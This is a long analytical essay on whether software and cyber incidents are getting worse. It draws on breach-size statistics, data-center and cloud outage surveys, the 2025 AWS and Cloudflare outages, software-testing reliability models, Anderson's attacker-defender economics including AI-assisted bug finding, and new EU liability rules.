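The only official estimate for an early event is the FBI's figure of $80 million for Melissa, a 1999 virus. Johansmeyer rejected it as an outlier and used $1.3 billion, about 16 times as much, though the FBI's figure may have covered only part of the damage. On his list, the 17 events up to 2008 cost an average of $19.5 billion and the seven since then an average of $3.5 billion. If the early estimates were between five and six times too high, the two averages would be equal.

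His choices between competing estimates also consistently make older incidents look larger relative to recent ones. For Klez, SoBig, Nimda and ILOVEYOU he took a figure at or near the top of the published range, and for MOVEit and CrowdStrike one at or near the bottom. He doubted the $5.4 billion estimate for CrowdStrike partly because it would make the event bigger than WannaCry, a ransomware worm from 2017. This is a poor reason, because the list is meant to show which events were bigger.

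The opposite choices would reverse the ranking. Using the lowest published estimate for SoBig and the highest for NotPetya, SoBig would have cost about $59 billion in today's money and NotPetya about $74 billion. This comparison is extreme, and the highest figure for NotPetya is probably far too high. But because the published estimates allow either ranking, they are weak evidence that the worst events have become smaller.

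### Why records break in a heavy tail

Data breaches offer a way around the problem of cost, because researchers can measure them by the number of people affected. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses and thefts of personal data between 2000 and 2008. For breaches of more than about 70,000 records, the chance that a breach is at least as large as V was:

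P(size ≥ V) = (70,000 / V)^b, with b = 0.7 ± 0.1

Here b is the tail exponent, and a smaller b means a heavier tail. With b = 0.7, about 20% of these large breaches involve at least 700,000 records (10^(−0.7) ≈ 0.2), and about 4% involve at least 7 million.

The largest of n breaches is typically about the size that one breach in n exceeds. Setting the chance given above equal to 1/n gives a typical largest size of 70,000 × n^(1/0.7). This is about 50 million records for 100 breaches and about 1.35 billion for 1,000, which is 27 times as many, even if the process generating them stays the same. By contrast, measuring ten times as many people would barely raise the height of the tallest, because human height has a thin tail.

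The result depends a good deal on the exponent.

| Tail exponent | Share of large breaches at least ten times the threshold | Growth in the typical largest event when there are ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3-fold |
| 1 | 10% | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 16% | 18-fold |
| 0.7 | 20% | 27-fold |
| 0.6 | 25% | 46-fold |

Total losses grow in a similar way. If breaches arrive at a steady rate, the total number of stolen records after t years grows in proportion to t^1.4, so doubling the time multiplies the total by about 2.7. Maillart and Sornette found that the distribution of breach sizes stayed the same from 2000 to 2008, while the number of breaches rose steeply until the middle of 2006. The number of breaches is therefore enough to explain the record breaches of those years.

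The formula can't hold forever, because a breach can't expose more people than exist. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) used 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015 to estimate a maximum size of about 200 million records. They expected this maximum to rise by half within five years. Such a maximum limits the 27-fold example, because after enough events the largest breach is already close to it.

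Wheatley and colleagues also found that the number of large breaches stayed at about 76 a year, while the tail exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. The total number of stolen records rose faster than a steady process with a ceiling would produce, so they concluded that breaches really were getting larger.

In 2016 and 2017, Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, 15 times the maximum that Wheatley and colleagues had estimated. They had warned that their model might not fit companies with very large user bases. But without a maximum, a rising total is weaker evidence that the underlying process is changing, because a steady process with a heavy enough tail also produces one.

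Their other evidence, which doesn't depend on the ceiling, is that the median large breach roughly doubled in size between 2007 and 2015, and the 90th percentile roughly tripled. More breaches alone would tend to make the largest one bigger, but wouldn't raise the median. Both increases were only modestly statistically significant (p = 0.03 and 0.04).

Edwards and colleagues found no growth in breach sizes over almost the same years, but they studied breaches of all sizes in the United States alone, so large breaches worldwide could still have grown.

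### More events or bigger ones?

The number of incidents has certainly grown, and in a heavy-tailed process that growth alone should produce new records. Cyentia's count rose almost sevenfold between 2008 and 2024. With a tail exponent of 0.7, that rise would make the typical largest breach about 16 times bigger. The real effect is probably smaller, because disclosure rules inflated the count and the largest breaches were always the hardest to hide.

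There is no sound evidence that the worst software incidents are getting more costly. No event since 2017 has clearly cost more than NotPetya, though Binance's losses could change the ranking of single-company thefts. This isn't good evidence that the worst incidents are getting less costly either. NotPetya was chronologically the third of the seven events since 2009 on Johansmeyer's list. If all seven came from the same unchanging process, the largest would be among the first three 43% of the time (3/7), so the four smaller events that followed could easily be luck.

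If the early cost estimates were right, the longer decline would be much harder to attribute to luck. All nine events with above-average costs are among the first 17 of the 24 on the list, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the order were random. The case that the largest incidents are getting smaller therefore depends almost entirely on whether email worms in the early 2000s really cost tens of billions of dollars, and the sources for those estimates are poor.

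It is plausible that data breaches grew in size up to 2015, but unproven that financial losses have grown. The increase in the number of incidents is well established. The distinction between larger and more frequent incidents matters less than it may seem for estimating the worst event of the next decade. If the number of events doubles and the tail exponent is 0.7, the typical largest one becomes 2.7 times bigger even if software and its suppliers become no more dangerous.

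## Do cloud services and data centers fail less often than they did?

Customers notice an outage within minutes, so outages are harder to hide than bugs or break-ins. Data centers and cloud services go down for different reasons. A data center is a building full of servers, and it goes down when its power, cooling or network connection fails. A cloud service is computing that a company such as Amazon or Google rents out over the internet. It usually goes down because of a bad update, a wrong setting or a failure in another service it relies on, while the buildings keep working.

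Data-center outages should resemble machine failures more than software failures. Batteries and generators tend to break one at a time, so a spare usually helps, whereas copies of a program tend to fail together, as Ariane 5's two inertial reference units did.

### Outages at data centers

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers and advises their operators, asks several hundred operators each year whether they had an outage that mattered in the previous three years. Its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) has the full series of results.

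| Survey year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with an outage in the past three years | 74% | 69% | 60% | 55% | 53% | 50% | 47% |

If outages occur at random, a 74% chance of an outage over three years implies a yearly chance of about 36%, and a 47% chance implies about 19%. The yearly chance nearly halved in six years, about as steep a drop as the recent fall in airliners' fatal accident rate. Most of the improvement came before 2023.

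Some of the fall comes from changes in who answered the survey. Larger, newer and better-run data centers make up more of the sample each year, so the average would improve even if no existing site did. But the question covers whole organisations, and an organisation that opens more sites has more chances of an outage, which would hide some of the improvement per site.

The worst outages have not become rarer in recent years. Uptime asks operators to rate their most damaging outage on a five-point scale, and the top two ratings, "serious" and "severe", made up 9% of answers in 2024 and 10% in both 2025 and 2026. That is about 5% of all operators each year, so the recent improvement was in milder outages.

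Power failures caused 56% of the most damaging outages in the 2026 survey, compared with 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2024. Fewer than 100 operators answered this question in each of the last two years, so the changes may be noise. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that the most common cause of power-related outages was the uninterruptible power supply, the equipment that keeps servers running until generators start.

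Outages are also getting more expensive. The share that cost at least $100,000 was 54% in the 2024 survey, 57% in 2025 and 71% in 2026, while the share above $1 million stayed near 20%. These figures are operators' own estimates, again from fewer than 100 people a year, and inflation pushes some outages over these fixed dollar thresholds.

Uptime also counts outages reported in the news, on social media and in company statements, and found 118 in 2020 and 122 in 2025. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of these sources as "poor", because the press mostly covers large failures of consumer services, and Uptime no longer records trivial outages. The share they classed as severe fell from 12% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, but the share in the next category down rose by eight percentage points. The share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row, partly because damaged cables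 take a long time to repair.

A physical failure can still be very destructive. In 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government site. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

### Outages at cloud services

Cloud service failures are much less well documented. In its 2019 outage report, Uptime Institute complained that providers usually said little about their failures and sometimes did not admit to them. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that public agencies assess the safety of cars, while cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation.

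The best-known attempt to fill the gap is *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* by Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016). They chose 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook, Netflix and Microsoft Azure, and searched the web for outages of each one in every month from 2009 to 2015. They read the first 30 results of each search and found 597 unplanned outages. About 69% of the reports included the outage's duration, which the researchers used to estimate each service's uptime.

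Over the period, 25 of the 32 services averaged less than 99.9% uptime (8.8 hours of downtime a year), and two averaged less than 99%. The true figures were probably worse, because some outages never made the news and others had no reported duration.

Gunawi and colleagues also grouped the outages by the age of the service and found that both old and young services failed. Their table, which leaves out about 20 outages, adds up to 81 in 2009, 57 in 2011, 115 in 2013 and 72 in 2015, with no clear trend. But the counts depend heavily on publicity. One social network averaged 23 recorded outages a year, over a quarter of the total, mostly because it announced them itself.

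The causes look quite different from those in Uptime's survey of data centers. Power made up 6% of the causes that Gunawi and colleagues could identify, compared with 16% for upgrades, 15% for network problems and 15% for bugs. Outages involving power fell from five in 2009 to one in 2014 and none in 2015, while upgrades caused seven in both 2009 and 2015. This fits the idea that companies learn to prevent mechanical failures more easily than software ones, though the numbers are small and 355 of the 597 outages had no known cause.

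These companies had plenty of spare equipment. Gunawi and colleagues found that a spare helps only if the system detects the failure, switches over correctly and has a working backup, and that each of these sometimes went wrong. In several cases the same bug disabled the main system and its backups.

More recent evidence on the trend is limited. Donnellan and colleagues report that outages caused by cloud companies and other outside suppliers became slightly less common relative to sample size between 2024 and 2025.

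### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB's address by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly draws up a plan of which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program, called Enactors, apply the plans.

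One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. Because its check was now out of date, the delayed Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia with no entries. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand.

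AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would survive losing one, but the fault could occur only because more than one was running.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, relies on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. When the database came back, so many servers sent check-in requests at once that the requests expired before EC2 could process them and were queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After engineers cleared the queue, new virtual computers started without working connections because of a backlog of network settings. The load balancers, which share traffic among servers, then took some healthy machines out of service because those machines had failed their tests.

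Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, had to wait until the early hours of 21 October for service to recover. For a while, Redshift users in other parts of the world could not run queries with their usual login details, because Redshift checked those details through northern Virginia. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, an outside internet monitoring company, puts the disruption at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services.

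A service that was down for the full fourteen and a half hours, with no other downtime, would have had 99.83% uptime for the year. Most of the services Gunawi and colleagues studied fell short of 99.9%, and a decade later a single outage could still put a service below that level.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the access permissions on a database. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a program queried this database every five minutes to build a file of traits that help distinguish bots from human visitors. After the change, the query also returned duplicate entries, and the file grew past the 200-trait limit of Cloudflare's traffic software, which normally used about 60. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw an error page.

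The code that crashed was written in Rust. Rust's memory safety stops an attacker from exploiting an overflow, but a Rust program can still shut down after an error that its programmers did not handle.

The cause was hard to spot because the permissions change reached the database in stages, which produced a mix of good and bad files. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. They restored most traffic after about three hours and everything else within six. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, and ThousandEyes notes that it had another on 5 December.

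The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 also began with a routine data file that the program reading it could not handle. Both companies send such files out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. Releasing the files in stages would catch more mistakes, but some customers would wait longer for protection.

### AI model services

Online AI services are the newest cloud services. ChatGPT has been public only since late 2022, so even a complete log of its outages would cover about four years. That is too short a period to show a trend, especially since the number of users grew enormously during it.

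Researchers have started to collect data on failures of AI services. Xiaoyu Chu and colleagues found in a 2025 study of outages at public AI services that ChatGPT failed less often than Anthropic's Claude but took longer to recover. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents at services running large language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and day-to-day operations. Only the infrastructure category could include anything like a data-center power cut.

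Uptime percentages may also make these services look more reliable than they are. A model that responds very slowly, or gives worse answers after a faulty update, may still count as available.

AI services depend on the same suppliers as other online services, and the November Cloudflare outage made ChatGPT unreachable for many people. Donnellan and colleagues don't yet cover the largest AI data centers in detail because most opened recently. They report that some companies built training sites quickly with relatively little backup equipment, though newer sites seem to have more. Customers may not notice when a training site loses power, but the company can lose expensive work.

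### Fewer outages with more dependents

Outages can become rarer while each one affects more people. Suppose 1,000 firms each run their own servers, which fail once every two years on average. They then move to a single cloud provider that fails once every ten years. The provider later grows to 10,000 customers without becoming less reliable.

| | Own servers | One provider, 1,000 firms | One provider, 10,000 firms |
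|---|---|---|---|
| Outages per year | 500 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Firms affected by each outage | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Outages per firm per year | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Firms affected per year, on average | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each firm loses service a fifth as often as it did with its own servers. But by the last column, twice as many firms lose service in an average year as at the start, and they all lose it on the same day.

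In Uptime's surveys, the share of computing that organisations ran in their own corporate data centers fell from 58% in 2020 to 38% in 2026, based on respondents' rough estimates. The rest is spread over many suppliers. Uptime thinks outages are becoming more expensive mainly because more businesses depend on each data center or group of data centers.

Failures that happen together can also do more damage than the same number spread over a year. If one shop's payment system fails, its customers can go next door, but if every shop on the street uses the same provider and that provider fails, they can't buy anything. Average uptime would not show the difference, because it is the same whether the shops lose those hours all at once or on different days.

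## Does software learn from failure as physical machines do?

Records of data-center and cloud outages fit the common view that engineers learn to prevent mechanical failures more easily than software failures. Researchers have attributed the difference to how programs behave, their complexity, the limits of testing, attackers, and who pays when something goes wrong. Good evidence supports each explanation, but each has exceptions.

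### Small changes with large effects

The computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained why he thought nobody could ever trust the software the shield needed.

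Traditional engineering deals mostly with things that change smoothly. If a steel beam bends by one centimetre under 10 tonnes and by two under 20, an engineer can confidently predict how far it will bend under 15. Software doesn't change smoothly. The conversion routine that destroyed the first Ariane 5 handled every value up to 32,767 and failed on anything larger, with no warning as the value approached the limit. A successful test on one input is therefore weak evidence that the software will handle the next one.

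Engineers can't test every input either. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Computer chips also have a huge number of possible states, but Parnas pointed out that they consist mostly of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Programs have little of this repetition.

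Safety margins don't carry over from physical machines to software. Engineers who are unsure of the load on a bridge can design it for three times the expected weight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this works only when engineers can identify the stress that causes failure, such as weight or heat. Software usually fails because of an unlucky combination of events, and engineers can't add a margin against those. In the Therac-25, for example, a key press coincided with a counter rolling over to zero.

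Some software is still very reliable. Smithsonian Magazine's *Practicing Safe Software* singles out the Apollo guidance programs, which guided astronauts to the moon and back with about 40,000 lines of code, a tenth as many as in a word processor it discusses. Certified flight software has a similarly good record. These programs can also fail on one input among billions, so that possibility alone doesn't explain why other software fails so often.

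Parnas's account also allows for learning from failure. He described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software in the field, and thought that software became reliable only through such changes. Much of his case against the missile shield was that nobody could test it realistically or repair it during a war. *Statement on SDI*, a draft from the same year filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, accuses the project's critics of being too ready to believe that computer science supported views they held for other reasons. That seems unfair to Parnas, who had never objected to military work before, but he did offer a professional judgement rather than a proof.

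### Complexity and tight coupling

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in 1986 that complexity is part of the nature of software. A larger program needs more kinds of parts, while a longer bridge mostly needs more of the same ones. Any two parts of a program may also interact, and the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 in a program with 100 parts to about 500,000 in one with 1,000. Brooks predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times more productive, or their programs ten times more reliable, within a decade.

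He also observed that people keep changing successful software, because it is easy to change and users always want something new. An airliner may fly for thirty years in much the same form, which gives engineers time to learn its weaknesses.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a broader argument in 1984, after studying the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. In some systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. In some, one step follows another too quickly for operators to intervene, which Perrow called tight coupling. He thought systems with both properties were bound to have serious accidents eventually, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions. The 2025 Amazon outage, in which copies of a program meant as a safeguard interfered with each other, fits his description well.

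But airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, and their accident rate fell for decades. Complexity isn't specific to software either. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a purely electronic system doing the same job as a complicated program would be just as hard to check. In their view, software makes it so easy to add features that designers usually build something more elaborate, when they could have used it to build something simpler and safer.

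### How slowly testing improves a program

If a program has a single bug that affects a fraction E of all possible tests, the chance that the bug goes undetected in t random tests is e^(−Et), which falls exponentially with t. Large programs improve much more slowly. A study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s found that the chance of failure fell in proportion to 1/t.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, explain why. Suppose testers fix each bug as soon as it causes a failure. If the program fails E times an hour after t hours of testing, it failed at least that often in every earlier hour, so the testers have already removed at least E × t bugs. They can't have removed more than the program contained at the start, so E can't be larger than that starting number divided by t. Brady and colleagues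 show that large programs stay close to a limit of this kind:

E ≈ k/t

Here k is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code and on how much of the program the tests cover. The law arises because some bugs show up far more often than others. After 1,000 hours of testing, testers have found most of the bugs that show up every 100 hours, and those that show up every million hours cause few failures. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in 1,000 hours. To reach an average of 10,000 hours between failures, testers therefore need to test for roughly 10,000 hours.

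Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. In another program they describe, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times longer. If the failure rate had fallen as 1/t, that time would have become nearly 12 times longer. The Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* plots how long 2,860 Linux kernel vulnerabilities survived, and the curve falls steeply for the first 1,000 days and then more slowly. A mixture of bugs that are easy and hard to find would produce that pattern, though a single steady rate of discovery also produces a curve that flattens with time.

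The 1/t law is steep for a safety learning curve, though it sounds pessimistic. The failure rate halves with every doubling of cumulative use (b = 1), so the yearly number of failures would stay level even if use grew by a steady percentage each year. If nobody changed a program and its users reported every failure, its failure rate would fall quickly with use.

Real programs improve more slowly, mainly because developers keep adding to them. Suppose 90% of a program's code has had 10 million hours of use and the other 10% is new, with 10,000 hours. If both parts started with the same quality, the new code would cause about 99% of the failures. Brady and colleagues similarly conclude that reusing well-tested components helps only until the new code around them causes most of the failures. Google's finding that most of Android's vulnerabilities are in recent code is also consistent with this.

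Test results also don't transfer well. Brady and colleagues report that a debugging team usually makes rapid progress and then stalls, but different testers then quickly find important new bugs in the same program. Customers also quickly find important new bugs, because they use the program in ways that neither team tried. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do.

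### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators expect a critical airliner system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They exclude software faults from that figure and rely on the DO-178 process instead. The one-in-a-billion limit isn't excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

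By the 1/t law, showing that a program fails only about once in a billion hours takes about a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure of a system that just met it.

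| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the expensive systems Butler and Finelli considered. Testing was practical only for systems that receive very few inputs. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 1.3 years, but a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second.

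Statistical models that predict future reliability from past repairs don't avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a small program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

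Littlewood and Strigini looked at the best possible result, a program that has never failed. If it has run for T hours without failure and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

T / (T + t)

A program that has run for a billion hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of lasting another billion. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another million is about 0.1%. The developers' record helps less than one might expect. If a method of writing software has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, a similar calculation gives a 92% chance (11/12) that it will succeed on the next.

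Engineers build very reliable machines from less reliable components by including spare parts. The software equivalent would be to have several teams write separate versions of the same program, so that the versions wouldn't all contain the same bug. Experiments found that this helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because the teams all struggle with the same difficult inputs.

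NASA specialists concluded that, since nobody could measure such reliability, engineers had to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious, because a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that the 737 MAX's software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

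Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers with much faster computers can now simulate enormous amounts of testing, but they point out that doubt then shifts to the simulation and to the automatic checker that decides whether each answer is right. If there is a 1% chance that the checker misses an important kind of error, a trillion successful tests can't make anyone more than about 99% sure that the program is free of that error. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a British nuclear reactor planned in 2011 was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, 100 times less often than a similar system twenty years earlier. Strigini (2025) describes a partial remedy in which engineers separately support a weaker claim, so that the system's failure rate still has a known limit if the main claim turns out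 to be wrong.

These calculations concern what people can know about a program before release, and careful developers may still write one that meets the target. Engineers learned how reliable airliners' software was mostly after the aircraft entered service. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year takes about 67 years to reach a billion hours, and many aircraft types together have reached it much faster. Cars, phones and cloud services accumulate hours of use faster still, but they are updated so often that little of that use is of the current version.

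### Anderson's attacker

Software that nobody attacks fails as machines do, in proportion to how often ordinary use triggers a fault. Attackers look for faults on purpose, and Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses a simple example to show why this favours them. Suppose Windows has a million bugs, and a tester would take a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker, who needs only one bug, would find one about every 1,000 hours by testing at random.

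The defender needs to have found that same bug. If she tests for ten million hours a year, she finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. She has tested for 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker, but has only a 1% chance of having fixed the bug he found. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the lower figures follow from its assumptions and appear in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his later textbook.) Even after a billion hours of testing, the chance is only about 63%, because random testing finds some bugs repeatedly and misses others.

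Anderson considered the objection that only 1% of bugs might matter for security. The attacker would then need 100,000 hours, which he could get by recruiting 100 helpers or trading information with other attackers, so his advantage would shrink but not disappear.

The example assumes that there are a great many bugs, each equally hard to find, and that both sides test at random, so what one finds doesn't affect what the other is likely to find. It also assumes that the defender fixes every bug immediately, which is generous to her. In the 1980s, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, and many customers put off installing fixes.

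Defenders can avoid this disadvantage by breaking one of these assumptions. A single change can remove a whole class of bugs, as Google's switch to Rust has nearly done for memory-safety flaws in new Android code. If 90% of the bugs were of one kind and a better compiler caught them all, the attacker would need 10,000 hours to find one instead of 1,000. Engineers can also keep the security-critical part of a system so small that they can find nearly all its bugs. Anderson doubted that companies would do this, because it makes work harder for the outside developers whose programs make a platform popular.

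### What cheap AI testing changes

AI tools have made testing cheaper for both sides. If both can test more by the same factor, Anderson's assumptions give a surprising result.

| Growth in both sides' testing | Bugs the attacker finds | Chance that the defender has found each one | Bugs left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
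| 500 times | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

The attacker gains at first, because he finds many more bugs while the defender has found only a small share of the total. After several billion hours of testing, the defender has found nearly all the bugs, and the attacker has almost none left to find. Schneier expects AI to produce much the same sequence.

But this optimistic result depends on all the bugs being equally hard to find. Brady and colleagues' model, in which some bugs are far harder to find than others, predicts that an attacker who tests for a hours after a defender has tested for d hours will find about k × ln(1 + a/d) bugs, where k is a constant. Only the ratio of their efforts matters, so if cheaper testing lets both do 1,000 times as much, the attacker still finds the same number of bugs. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, by Anderson, reaches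 the same conclusion about publishing a program's code, which makes bugs easier for both sides to find.

Anderson compared that result to theorems about ideal auctions, which are useful because they show which departures from the ideal matter. Several departures seem important for AI testing. Software companies have their own source code, and some got the strongest models before the public did, which favours defenders. If both sides use the same model, they will also tend to find the same bugs, so a defender who searches first can remove most of what an attacker would have found. Anderson assumed that the two sides search independently, so this departure also favours defenders.

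Attackers' main advantage over defenders is that they don't have to repair the bugs they find. Anderson predicted in 2001 that a defender would report so many bugs that Microsoft would ignore the reports. The Firefox team has kept up so far, but only by more than doubling the share of its effort that goes into security fixes.

Correlated bugs can also make a system fail suddenly. The processors that protect PINs in cash machines had been used for about 20 years with little outside scrutiny. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson says the technology became largely ineffective.

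### Who pays for a failure

Cash machines also provided the best evidence that incentives matter. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Anderson reports that the European banks became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. The banks had similar technology, so the difference probably came largely from the rules about who paid.

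Weak security also harms people who had no part in the choice. Computer owners might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but few would pay even $1 to stop criminals from using their computers to attack Amazon. Software companies are similarly tempted to neglect security, because the first to enter a market can lock in customers who would find it expensive to switch. Anderson argued that it was therefore rational to ship a product early and fix it later. Parnas had noted in 1985 that most products came with a warranty, while software often came with a statement disclaiming one.

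Customers can't easily reward better companies either. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the two security economists' explanation that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for better code. Independent evaluation is supposed to help, but under the schemes that European governments introduced in the 1990s, the software company chose and paid the laboratory, so it had a reason to look for the most lenient one. For manned space flight, NASA instead hired a competitor of the company that built the system and paid the competitor according to how many bugs it found.

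Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* describes incentives as becoming as important as technical design. Incentives don't explain everything, though. The organisations behind Ariane 5 made their mistake even though the rocket they lost was their own, and Google made Android safer without a law making it liable for flaws. Incentives are better at explaining why companies don't use methods they already know than why they fail to foresee a fault.

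### New liability rules

Studies of security economics had begun to influence European policy by 2012, according to *Security Economics*. The European Union has since passed two laws that change who pays.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Volunteers who write free software outside any business are exempt.

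The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A missing security update can count as a defect, and a company can't reduce its liability because a hacker also contributed to the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technical case would be too difficult for the victim to prove. In the British Horizon cases, by contrast, courts presumed that the software worked correctly, and postmasters struggled to get the evidence to show otherwise.

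The directive will probably have a limited effect on the losses that earlier sections described. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and lost personal data, but it doesn't cover businesses or purely financial losses. So a factory that ransomware shuts for five weeks gets nothing, and neither does someone who sends their savings to a fake cryptocurrency exchange. The directive's effect on safety will take years to measure, because older products stay in use.

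The United States has done less. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass such a law before the administration ended.

### Public investigations

The aviation industry learns from crashes partly because independent investigators examine them and publish what they find, so a competitor can fix the same fault. There have been good investigations of software failures, including those of the Therac-25 and Ariane 5, but they are rare.

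In 2022 the United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a permanent body modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Its members came from the government and private companies, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. It published three reports, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, on a gang of mostly young hackers called Lapsus$, and on a 2023 break-in at Microsoft that let Chinese hackers read senior officials' emails. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in, and Microsoft promised to follow its recommendations. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

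The EU's reporting rules only partly replace such a body. Companies send their reports to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and those agencies don't have to publish a full account of each case.

Some companies publish their own explanations of failures, as Amazon and Cloudflare did in detail within days of their 2025 outages. But CrowdStrike's public explanation of its outage was not enough to prevent a similar one at Cloudflare 16 months later.

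Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that standards recommend stricter methods for more critical software, but that after decades of use there was little hard evidence of how well these methods worked. Nobody was recording, for example, how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini attributed the lack of evidence partly to commercial incentives to keep such information secret.

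### Should anyone compare safety with security?

Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* argues that these explanations are reasons to drop the comparison. A seatbelt protects against crashes, whose physics never changes, whereas attackers study each defence and look for a way around it. A seatbelt also works the same way in every car and needs no decisions, while a security tool depends on how each company sets it up. Standardising security tools can increase the danger, as when one flaw in a popular VPN device exposes thousands of companies at once. The article adds that society demands full investigations of plane crashes because they kill people, while most security failures are an inconvenience.

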